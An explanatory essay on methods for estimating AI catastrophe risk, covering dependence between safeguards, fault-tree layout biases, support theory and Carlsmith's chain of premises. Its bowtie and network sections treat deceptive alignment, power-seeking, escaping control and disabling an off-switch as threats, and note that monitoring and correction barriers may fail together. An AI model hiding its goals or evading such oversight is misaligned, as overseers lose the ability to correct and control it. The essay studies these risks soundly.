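The choice of copula matters more as the failures become rarer, and the expert's answer doesn't help the modeller choose one. Werner and colleagues recognise this problem and found limited experience of eliciting copulas, most of it in banking and insurance.

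One method they review deals with the tails directly, and actuaries reportedly found it easy. The expert lists the events that could make the first quantity extreme. For each event, she estimates how likely it is if the first quantity is extreme, and how likely the second quantity is to be extreme if the event happens. The modeller multiplies each pair of estimates and adds the products to get the probability that the second quantity is extreme when the first is. For the safeguards, with rushing as the only listed event, this gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, close to the correct 0.325. The method double-counts if the listed events overlap.

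Correlations also become unmanageable as a model grows. Ten quantities form 45 pairs, and the correlations for those pairs have to be compatible with each other. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C can't have a correlation of zero. An expert who judges each pair separately could easily give incompatible answers.

### One cause counted as two events

Dependence is worst when two events in the model are really the same event. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, give the example of a computer with two processing units, each of which fails if its own processor or the power supply they share fails. That single power supply appears under both branches of the tree.

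Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the computer's memory, that each processor fails with probability 0.1 and the shared power supply with probability 0.05. Each unit then fails with probability 0.145. The probability that both units fail is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.1²) = 0.0595, because losing the power supply disables both. Treating the two appearances of the power supply as separate events gives 0.145² = 0.021, which is almost three times too low. At an OR gate, the same mistake makes the estimate too high. The tree with two power supplies gives 0.27 for the probability that at least one unit fails, when the correct answer is 0.23.

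A model of AI catastrophe could list the same cause twice under different names. "Criminals obtain a dangerous model" might appear under misuse and "a hostile state obtains a dangerous model" under war, even though a single theft from one developer would lead to both. The theft should be one node with arrows to both pathways.

Adding common-cause terms can cause double counting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that some of its plant models put the same emergency diesel generators into several overlapping groups, each with its own probability of a shared failure. It now advises putting redundant components at a single-unit site in only one group.

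### AI capabilities that move together

Jackson and colleagues think independence is rarely justified in AI risk models, although most current models assume it. Their main example is that capabilities tend to improve together, so an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Such dependence affects the uncertainty about probabilities as well as the events themselves.

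A cyberattack might have three steps, each of which succeeds with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, depending on how capable future AI models are. If both values are equally likely, the average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.125 for the whole attack. But if the same level of capability determines all three probabilities, the attack succeeds with probability 0.2³ = 0.008 in one case and 0.8³ = 0.512 in the other, an average of 0.26. Multiplying the averages would then give an estimate that is too low by about a factor of two, even if the average for each step were exactly right.

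### A network in place of a chain

One public Bayesian network of misaligned AI risk, an entry for a forecasting prize, tries to represent shared causes using eleven yes-or-no nodes. Earlier estimates, such as the one in Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, multiplied probabilities along a single chain of premises. In the network, a catastrophe requires that somebody builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that it has misaligned goals, can escape human control and has enough power to do the damage. "Viable AGI design" is a parent of all four conditions. Another node represents whether people have an incentive to build and deploy the system, which depends on whether they can see that it is dangerous.

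The creator's results, with one standard deviation of uncertainty, are:

| Event | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | 31.6% ± 10.0 | 58.1% ± 11.6 |
| Misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe | 1.7% ± 1.3 | 6.5% ± 4.3 |
| The same, if AGI exists | 5.3% ± 3.4 | 11.2% ± 6.9 |

The network's structure is more useful than its totals, because several inputs come from work published in 2020 and 2021, and the creator, who is not an AI expert, describes others as placeholders. With the central inputs for 2070, ignoring their uncertainty, the network gives 1.6%. Treating its nodes as independent, while keeping each node's overall probability the same, gives only 0.5%. Most of that difference comes from the shared parent, a viable design. None of the four conditions can occur without it, so they tend to occur together.

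Dependence lowers the estimate elsewhere. If developers can see that a system has misaligned goals and could escape control, the probability that there is an incentive to deploy it falls to 1%. If the incentive were independent of these dangers but had the same overall probability, the estimate would rise from 1.6% to 2.4%.

Another shared parent, "system blindness", hardly changes the estimate. It means that the people deploying the AGI don't understand the environment in which it will operate. It has probability 0.4 and, if there is a viable design, raises the probabilities of misaligned goals and of escaping control from 0.6 to 0.8 each. The formula for a common cause adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.0096 to the independent value of 0.4624. This 2% increase is far smaller than the uncertainty about either number.

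The creator argues that multiplying a chain of premises oversimplifies the structure. But by the chain rule, an expert who judged each premise given all the earlier ones could also get 1.6% from a chain. She would have to account for the shared causes in her head, though, while the network lets her judge them one at a time.

### A bowtie with sums and products

A preprint from June 2026 estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, with threats on the left, the top event (loss of control) in the middle, consequences on the right, and barriers between them. Each of the six threats has two or three preventive barriers. The preprint multiplies each threat's probability by the failure probabilities of its barriers, then adds the six results.

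For deceptive alignment, in which an AI system hides its real goals, the calculation is 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7%. With the most likely input values, the six threats together come to 12.4%. A simulation that varies the inputs gives a median of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

Adding the pathways' probabilities assumes that the pathways are mutually exclusive. But an AI system could hide its goals, seek power and disable its off-switch in a single future, and the sum might count that future three times. The sum is 0.124. The probability that at least one pathway occurs would be 0.118 if the pathways were independent, and 0.027 if the others occurred only when the most likely one did.

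Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities assumes that the barriers fail independently, which may make the estimate too low. For deceptive alignment, the barriers are training the system to accept correction, monitoring it, and using alignment techniques that keep working as the system becomes more capable. A system able to defeat one of these could probably defeat the others. If each threat's barriers failed together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the probabilities of the six pathways would add up to 0.38, three times the published figure.

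The narrow interval also depends on treating the inputs as independent. In each run, the simulation draws every input separately, so a high value for one threat tends to cancel out a low value for another. But an expert who is too optimistic about one threat may be too optimistic about them all. When the preprint's sensitivity analysis raises or lowers only the six threat probabilities together, the result ranges from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the 90% interval. The preprint acknowledges that correlated failures could make its estimate too low, but still presents the narrow interval as a sign of robustness.

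### How much dependence is worth modelling?

There is a serious case for leaving dependence out. Jackson and colleagues warn that the new parameters may be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose, which they consider a strong argument for small models. Participants in their workshop also doubted that extra detail was worthwhile with such poor data, since it can create a false sense of accuracy.

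In 1998, faulty packing disabled both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, which had two kinds of pump partly so that they wouldn't fail together. Nuclear engineers have decades of failure records, but the NRC still recommends not modelling such shared parts explicitly, because the limited data would probably add more uncertainty than the extra terms are worth. It suggests treating the possible underestimate as an uncertainty in the evaluation.

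Including dependence can also make an estimate too high. The NRC had applied common-cause figures for components within one reactor unit to similar components in neighbouring units. A preliminary review then found that only about 10% of recorded common-cause events involved more than one unit. Until it has better figures, the agency tells analysts to multiply the cross-unit parameters by 0.1. The NRC notes in another report that overestimating common-cause failures could affect decisions about risk.

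Leaving out a dependence parameter sets it to zero without removing the uncertainty about it, and zero is probably the least believable value for two safeguards run by the same developer. If an expert can say only that β is between 0.05 and 0.4, the probability that both fail is between 0.014 and 0.044. That range is wide, but all of it is above the 0.01 that independence gives.

A modeller can therefore start with the limits, which need no extra judgements. If the decision would be the same at both ends of the range, the modeller can leave the dependence out. If not, eliciting a single common-cause node or beta factor at the AND gate is a better use of an expert's time than eliciting 45 correlations, and the modeller can then vary the elicited value to see whether it matters. The extra question is worth asking for the two safeguards, where the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1,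 but usually not for the OR gate in the running example, where the range is only 0.03 to 0.06.

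## Does listing more pathways raise the probability experts give?

Listing more pathways usually raises the probability experts give. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people's answers depend partly on how finely a diagram divides the possibilities and on what it leaves out. The calculations so far ignore this and treat an expert's probability for misuse or war as a fixed belief to be recorded. A model of AI catastrophe can therefore give the wrong total even if its tables are small and its shared causes have their own nodes.

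### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, varied the layout of a fault tree for the event "a car fails to start". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. The full tree had six named branches, with more specific causes under each, and a seventh branch called "all other problems". For 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, participants estimated how many delays each branch caused, and their estimates had to add up to 100.

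One group of 93 people saw the full tree. Two smaller groups of students, with 29 and 26 members, saw "pruned" trees with three of the branches missing. The instructions told everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities. These were the average answers, as proportions:

| Branch | Full tree | Without starting, ignition and mischief | Without battery, fuel and engine |
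|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | – |
| Starting system | 0.195 | – | 0.357 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | – |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | – | 0.343 |
| Other engine problems | 0.076 | 0.116 | – |
| Mischief | 0.051 | – | 0.073 |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.227 |

Removing a branch from the diagram, such as ignition failure, doesn't make that failure less likely, so the shares of the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems". In the first pruned tree, that category should have risen from 0.078 to 0.468, but it rose only to 0.140, so it received just 16% of the missing share. In the second pruned tree, it should have risen to 0.611 but rose only to 0.227, so it received 28% of the missing share.

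The students assigned the rest to the branches they could still see. The first pruned group answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist. Scaling up the full-tree shares for battery, fuel, engine and "other" so that they add up to one gives 0.43, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.13, and this group gave 0.43, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.14. The group without the battery branch did a little better, perhaps because a flat battery is easy to remember.

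The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" 0.060. Sixteen saw the first pruned tree and gave it 0.215, when it should have been 0.441. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a bit harsh, since the mechanics assigned 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree, though the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased by pruning, but still did not adjust fully.

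Because the answers had to add up to 100, people had to assign the missing share to the remaining answers. A second study removed that restriction by asking students how likely a starting failure was from all causes together. Those who saw a pruned tree gave a lower total than those who saw the full one. This result is more worrying for AI risk, because modellers usually want the total. If war is missing from the diagram, experts will probably underestimate the probability of catastrophe. If they are instead told that a catastrophe has happened and asked to divide the probability among the pathways, they will probably assign too much to misuse and loss of control.

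Fischhoff and colleagues also found that presenting a branch as two branches increased its perceived importance. If a modeller splits loss of control into "AI systems seize power suddenly" and "people gradually lose the ability to correct AI systems", but leaves misuse whole, they should therefore expect experts to give loss of control a larger combined share.

### Why "other" gets too little

At least three things could explain why people underestimate "all other problems". They may fail to think of the missing causes (availability). They may think of a cause but put it under a branch still visible in the tree, because it could reasonably belong there (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility).

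Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations for the underestimation. They isolated availability by separately observing which causes people came up with, assessed ambiguity by looking at how people sorted causes into categories, and tested credibility by varying how believable the story accompanying the tree was. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse wherever the categories or causes were unclear. Credibility caused none of the underestimation, even though participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like.

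These explanations call for different remedies. If experts trust the diagram too much, a warning that it is incomplete might be enough, though the car study's instructions included one and participants still overlooked the missing causes. Experts who haven't thought of a pathway need help thinking of it, while clearer definitions would help those who can't tell where it belongs. For example, if "war" is missing from the diagram, an expert may remember the state that attacks its rival with a widely available model but count that attack under misuse.

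### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler proposed a general explanation for effects like these in *Support Theory* (1994). In ordinary probability theory, an event has one probability, however you describe it. In support theory, people judge descriptions, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, as opposed to B, is

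P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support.

"AI catastrophe" is an implicit disjunction, in Brenner and Koehler's terms, because it covers several possibilities without listing them. "A catastrophe through misuse, loss of control, war or some other pathway" is an explicit disjunction. Unpacking means replacing the implicit description with the explicit one, which according to the theory has at least as much support. Listing possibilities may remind people of some they had forgotten, or make the listed ones seem more important.

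Suppose, with invented numbers, that "AI catastrophe" has a support of 10, "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 90, and unpacking either description raises its support by 40%.

| What the question unpacks | Support for catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Judged probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 90 | 0.100 |
| Catastrophe | 14 | 90 | 0.135 |
| No catastrophe | 10 | 126 | 0.074 |
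| Both | 14 | 126 | 0.100 |

Tversky and Koehler confirmed in experiments that people give an event a lower probability when the ways it could fail to happen are listed separately. Fault trees for AI catastrophe list many ways a catastrophe could happen but leave out the ways it could be avoided, such as safeguards holding or governments restricting the most dangerous systems.

The theory also predicts that when people judge mutually exclusive possibilities separately, their probabilities tend to add up to more than the probability they give for the whole. Psychologists call this subadditivity. Overlap can look like subadditivity, because the probabilities of pathways that can occur together may correctly add up to more than the probability of catastrophe. The 18 risk estimates in the survey of 272 experts, for example, don't prove subadditivity. A test that rules out overlap needs mutually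 exclusive events, such as each pathway being the first to occur.

Listing more pathways raises experts' probabilities more when the same evidence fits several pathways. For example, the release of a much more capable AI model might seem to support misuse, loss of control and war equally. If experts assume a catastrophe has occurred and judge which pathway came first, the shares must add up to 100%, so all three can rise only if "other" falls. But an expert who considers one pathway at a time may raise all three without lowering "other".

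Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. A modeller could therefore ask experts in how many of 1,000 possible futures misuse causes a catastrophe. That probably won't solve the problem of missing branches, though, because the car study asked about frequencies too.

### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards giving every listed option the same share. They suggest that people typically start from equal probabilities, the "ignorance prior", and then adjust them too little to reflect what they believe. People's answers therefore depend on how the analyst has partitioned, or divided up, the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

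*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such answers as a mixture of a person's underlying belief and an equal-shares term. For an event that covers k of the n listed options, a simple version is

judged probability = w × k/n + (1 − w) × belief,

where w is the weight on equal shares. Suppose an expert's underlying belief in an AI catastrophe is 0.1 and w is 0.3. If the options are "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe", she gives catastrophe

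(0.3 × 1/2) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.22.

If the options are misuse, loss of control, war and "no AI catastrophe", three of the four describe a catastrophe, and together they get

(0.3 × 3/4) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.295.

Neither her belief nor the event has changed. If the question instead had one option for catastrophe and three for ways of avoiding it, her answer would be 0.145.

The pull also shrinks the differences between pathways. In the running example, the expert's belief of 0.1 divides among misuse, loss of control and war in the ratio 2:3:1, so she considers loss of control three times as likely as war. But her four-option answers would be 0.110 for loss of control and 0.087 for war, a ratio of only about 1.3.

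The choice between merged and separate nodes also matters here, because a merged node with four states starts each pathway at 1/4, while a yes-or-no node starts it at 1/2. The table below shows the probabilities that an expert who privately agrees with the running example would give when judging the pathways directly in three layouts. It includes a smaller weight because 0.3 is probably too high for rare events.

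| Question | Probability of catastrophe, w = 0.3 | Probability of catastrophe, w = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question about catastrophe | 0.191 | 0.072 |
| One question about which pathway comes first, if any | 0.266 | 0.080 |
| Three yes-or-no questions, joined by an OR gate | 0.416 | 0.100 |

The expert's underlying probability is 0.059 in every row. Separate nodes are still the better design for the reasons given earlier, but each one adds a bias towards 1/2, and the OR gate accumulates these biases.

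I would use this formula to predict which way a change of layout will push the answer, but not the size of the bias in an actual elicitation. With w at 0.3, the formula implies that nobody could give a probability below 0.15 in answer to a yes-or-no question, which is obviously false. People who are confident that an event is rare must put much less weight on equal shares.

It also suggests that differences between answers within one layout are more reliable than the answers themselves. Suppose a new safeguard lowers the expert's belief from 0.10 to 0.05. With two options and w at 0.3, her answer falls from 0.22 to 0.185. Both answers are more than twice her belief at the time, but the equal-shares term cancels when you subtract them, so the difference of 0.035 is 70% of the true change.

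Wording can change the partition even if the modeller lists no pathways. In a standard example, people asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, Sunday or not. People asked which day will be hottest, and then how likely it is to be Sunday, tend to think of seven. Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that answers moved towards 1/2 with the first wording and towards 1/7 with the second. Similarly, "Will misuse cause the first AI catastrophe?" and "Which pathway will cause the first AI catastrophe?" could get different probabilities for misuse.

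### When the effects weaken or reverse

A later replication of that work, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports partition dependence but found that the effect depends more on context than expected. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* asked non-experts for lower and upper probabilities, so they could have given a range instead of committing to an equal share, but their answers still depended on the partition.

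The claim that unpacking raises probabilities has weaker support. Wisniewski and colleagues compared people's judgments of general descriptions with their judgments of descriptions that listed examples. They found no evidence that listing examples raised the answers, and untypical examples lowered them. Sloman and colleagues reported similar decreases in 2004. A likely reason is that people interpret a general description through its most typical cases. Someone who hears "AI catastrophe" may already be imagining a takeover or an engineered pandemic. If the question says "an AI catastrophe, such as one caused by a faulty translation system or by some other route", they think about the strange example instead of the plausible ones, and the whole event seems less likely.

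Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. *The Relation Between Probability and Evidence Judgment* found sums both above and below one, and revised the theory to allow people to treat the possibility they are asked about differently from the alternative. An expert's probability of catastrophe and her probability of avoiding it might therefore not add up to one.

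None of the fault-tree experiments above was about AI, so it would be a mistake to apply their numbers to it. Knowledge reduced the pruning effect, and AI researchers know more about AI than students know about cars. But no AI researcher has seen an AI catastrophe, whereas the mechanics had seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start. An expert may resist the effect when she judges whether attackers can defeat a model's safeguards, because testers can try that in a laboratory. She may be as vulnerable as a student when she judges whether some unlisted pathway will lead to catastrophe.

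### Choosing the branches

The most obvious precaution is to describe all the pathways at a similar level of detail. Suppose the expert from the running example judges which pathway comes first, with w at 0.3. If we ignore the small correction for overlap, she gives 0.096 to loss of control and 0.089 to misuse. If the modeller splits loss of control in two, its parts get a total of 0.141 and misuse falls to 0.074. A reader of the results might conclude that loss of control deserves almost twice as much attention as misuse, even though about 90% of the gap comes from the split.

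Balancing catastrophe against its absence is harder, because there is no natural way to count the scenarios in which nothing goes wrong. But before asking for a total probability, the modeller can discuss with the expert how each pathway might fail to end in catastrophe. This gives the expert some reasons to expect no catastrophe, without adding nodes to the model.

The model also needs an explicit branch for "other". If the modeller asks for its probability straight away, the expert may treat it as a small remainder. She could first list every pathway she can think of that doesn't fit under misuse, loss of control or war. The modeller can then prompt her with different kinds of pathway, such as a failure of infrastructure that depends on AI, or a slow breakdown of institutions in which no single event is decisive. These prompts should be plausible, because untypical examples can lower the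 probability she gives. The expert needs the same help if "other" enters the model as the leak in a noisy-OR table.

Prompts can also make "other" too large. The 20% median for "other scenarios" in the survey of 75 researchers could mean that they take unknown pathways seriously. But an equal share among the survey's six options is 17%, so it could also mean that many of them had no firm opinion about "other" and stayed close to an equal split. Asking them what they had in mind could help show which is true. An expert who gives 20% and can describe several pathways probably has a firmer opinion than one who can't name any, though being unable to name any doesn't prove that 20% is too high.

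### Comparing two partitions

A modeller can check how much the layout matters by asking about the same event with two partitions. If the formula above is right, the two answers are even enough to work out the expert's underlying belief. From answers of 0.22 with two options and 0.295 with four,

w = (0.295 − 0.22) / (3/4 − 1/2) = 0.3,

belief = (0.22 − 0.3 × 1/2) / 0.7 = 0.1.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* takes a similar approach to judgments of how much different factors should count in a decision. Employees of an electric utility said how much weight to give environmental and economic factors when choosing how to expand the electricity system. The paper estimates and corrects the bias in their answers by assuming that people start with equal weights and adjust too little.

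For probabilities of catastrophe, I would use the correction as a rough check at most. If the expert rounds her answers to 0.2 and 0.3, the same calculation gives w = 0.4 and a belief of zero. She may also remember her first answer and repeat it to be consistent. Giving each partition to a random half of the panel avoids the memory problem, but experts disagree so much about AI risk that a difference between the two halves might not be detectable in a small panel.

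The modeller also can't tell from a gap between the two answers which one is better. The "correct" values of 0.468 and 0.611 in the car study came from people who saw the full tree, and nobody in that comparison checked repair records. Those people may have been closer to the truth because the tree reminded them of real causes, or they may have assigned too much probability to rare causes because the tree listed them. Counting breakdowns could settle this for cars.

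For AI catastrophe, the modeller can at least ask the expert why her answer changed. Suppose she gives a higher total after seeing "war" as a separate branch. If she hadn't considered war before, the longer list has probably corrected an omission. If she had already included war in her first answer and has learned nothing new about it, the increase probably comes from the layout. If she can't explain the change, the honest course is to report both totals with the list of pathways she saw each time.

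## Does dividing one pathway into more steps lower the probability?

Dividing a pathway into more steps often lowers the probability that an expert's answers imply, although it shouldn't. By the chain rule, a modeller can replace one step with two without changing the result, provided the expert judges the second step assuming the first has happened. But each answer may be slightly wrong, and multiplying the answers compounds their errors.

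Suppose a pathway has six steps, each with probability 0.8 given the earlier ones, so the whole pathway has probability 0.8⁶ = 0.26. An expert who judges every step at 0.7 gets 0.7⁶ = 0.12. Each estimate is only an eighth too low, but the product is less than half the true value. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. If she judges three steps at 0.7 and three at 0.9, she gets 0.25.

The number of steps therefore matters most when the errors all lean the same way, as they do if people avoid extreme probabilities. Take the pull towards equal shares from the previous section, with a weight of 0.2. An expert who believes that a step has probability b then answers 0.1 + 0.8b. The table shows what happens when a modeller divides the same pathway, with a probability of 0.26, into different numbers of equally likely steps:

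| Steps | Her belief about each step | Her answer for each step | Product of her answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

The expert's answer to the single question is too high, and the probabilities calculated from the long chains are too low. This expert never assigns a step a probability above 0.9, so a modeller could push the result as close to zero as desired by adding steps.

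### Carlsmith's six premises

The most discussed chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers whether AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. His argument has six premises, and he judges each one assuming the earlier ones are true.

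Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Twenty-one of them answered separately in September 2022. Others then joined them to debate the questions as a group, and the forecasters gave final answers in May 2023. The right-hand column below shows the median final answers.

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
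|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
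| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate** | **about 5%** | **1%** |

Carlsmith didn't put much trust in his total. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by only about a seventh, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 74%, doubles the product to 10%.

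He also discusses how multiplying the premises' probabilities could mislead him. He might fail to imagine how much he would change his mind if the earlier premises turned out true. He might be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise lowers the product. And a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, which makes the product a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

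As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than his six-premise estimate. If using more premises biased the estimate downward, the three-premise version should have come out higher. The test is weak because he had tried to keep his answers consistent and, as he notes, was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

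### Did the superforecasters' chain come out too low?

The superforecasters' estimates don't consistently show that multiplying gives low answers. In their first round, the medians multiplied to 0.9%, while the median overall estimate was 0.3%. Their later overall estimate of 1% was five times the product of their medians. Multiplying medians combines answers from different people, so a gap in either direction can appear even if each person's answers are consistent.

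In the public spreadsheet of individual answers, about a dozen of the 21 overall estimates in the first round are just the product of that person's six answers. These aren't separate judgements of the outcome, so they can't show whether multiplying is biased. A few people's overall estimates differed from the product, and not always upwards. One person's answers multiply to 16%, but their overall estimate was 12%.

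The largest discrepancy may come from a misunderstanding. One forecaster gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% for the catastrophe as a whole, although the six premise answers multiply to only 0.007%. The last three look like absolute probabilities. If the 5% among them was the overall chance that humanity loses power, it already included the chance that the earlier premises come true, and multiplying by those premises again counted them twice. The modeller can't recover the intended answers without asking the forecaster, but can spot the problem by comparing the product with the 5% given for the whole catastrophe.

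The superforecasters also judged a similar outcome more directly. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that losing control of it leads to extinction or a drastically worse future by 2200. Together these give 2.4%, twelve times the product of the premises. Some of the difference should be expected, because this question covered an extra 130 years and didn't require the AI to seek power.

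### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects catastrophe by default, argues against this kind of calculation in general. His main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. At 50% each, his chance of passing the other two would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

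Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy and attributes it to the same three problems Carlsmith lists: people don't fully condition each stage on the earlier ones, they prefer middling probabilities, and they overlook other routes to the outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, points out that the market price corresponded to roughly 80% for one remaining stage and 90% for the other. Both numbers would have sounded overconfident to anyone estimating them in advance.

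A simple model shows how much the conditioning matters. Suppose a candidate is either strong, with a 0.85 chance of passing any stage, or weak, with a 0.15 chance, and the two are equally likely. Each stage on its own then has a probability of 0.50. But every stage the candidate passes is evidence of strength, so the correct answers for the six stages rise:

0.50, 0.75, 0.83, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85.

The six stage probabilities multiply to 0.19, twelve times the result of using 0.50 for every stage. Once the candidate has passed four stages, the chance of passing the last two is 0.72, close to the market's figure.

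The election is only one case, though, and Yudkowsky chose it after seeing how it was turning out. He accepts that a low probability might have been reasonable in August 2015. The later market prices are evidence specifically against Silver's estimate of 50% for each of the last two stages.

Overlooked routes are easier to deal with, because a modeller can add them. In Carlsmith's estimate, the first two premises hold and the third fails in 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 31% of futures. If 5% of those futures still led to a catastrophe through power-seeking AI, they would add 1.6 percentage points to his 5.1%. That is in line with the one or two points he suggests adding for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. A Bayesian network can include such routes if the modeller gives each premise after the first two probabilities, one for when the previous premise is true and one for when it is false.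 A chain of six premises then needs 11 probabilities instead of 6.

### If survival needs the long chain

Some critics of Carlsmith's report think he divided the wrong outcome. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a conjunctive model like his treats catastrophe as requiring several conditions, while a disjunctive model treats any one of several conditions as enough. The first corresponds to an AND gate and the second to an OR gate. Kaj Sotala argued in 2018 that AI risk is disjunctive, because AI could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe in many ways.

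In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022) puts the probability of ruin above 90%. In his view, humanity survives only if many things all go right. The state of the world has to give developers time and a workable plan, researchers have to solve the technical problem of making AI safe, and the organisation that builds the AI has to recognise a real solution and keep its technology from leaking. If survival required ten such things, each with probability 0.8 given that the earlier ones went right, the probability of survival would be 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

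This calculation can go wrong in the same ways as Carlsmith's. If each of the ten probabilities should have been 0.95, the probability of survival is 0.60 instead of 0.11. Soares acknowledges that the conditions are correlated, because a society able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the rest. He therefore accepts that survival is more probable than the product of the ten probabilities, and that listing more problems can't reduce its probability below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. If there were a 10% chance that people become competent enough to handle every problem, the probability of survival would be at least 10%, however long the list became.

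A list of ways to fail can also hide a step that must happen for failure to occur. One reader of Soares's post objected that it assumed, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. An expert who gave that step a probability of 0.3 would reach a very different total. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns of the opposite of the error Yudkowsky describes. Ten independent routes with a probability of 0.02 each give a total of 0.18, but someone reluctant to go below 0.10 for any route gets 0.65.

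Choosing between the two framings doesn't by itself change a model. In the running example, a 0.059 probability of catastrophe is the same claim as a 0.941 probability of avoiding one. But the framing changes the questions experts answer, and people who avoid extreme answers will tend to understate the probability of whichever outcome the modeller has broken into a long chain of steps.

The number of steps also explains little of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low". His own estimate uses three probabilities, 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith's three-premise version gives 4.6%, so most of the gap comes from their different beliefs about AI.

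### The case for dividing a pathway

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends a chain of probabilities that Yudkowsky had criticized. Kaufman had used it to estimate the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future technology revives someone whose body was frozen after death. He had judged each step on the assumption that the earlier ones went well, and he left out other routes because he thought they were much less likely. He concedes that it is hard to imagine several successes in a row, and that his first version had so many "other" categories that together they implied a 75% chance of failure. But he thinks the method is good in general. Businesses use it to predict what share of website visitors will become customers, by estimating how many complete each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate.

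Unlike modellers of AI catastrophe, online businesses can count how many people complete each step. Still, Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* reports that experienced forecasters like using quantitative models, and a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, remembers its best forecasters multiplying the probabilities of stages "all the time".

An expert who judges the whole outcome at once can also make mistakes. In an experiment published by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel in 1973, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. Most preferred the seven draws, although the probability of seven reds is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, which is less than 0.50. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained such results by anchoring, in which people start from the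 0.9 and adjust too little for the number of draws.

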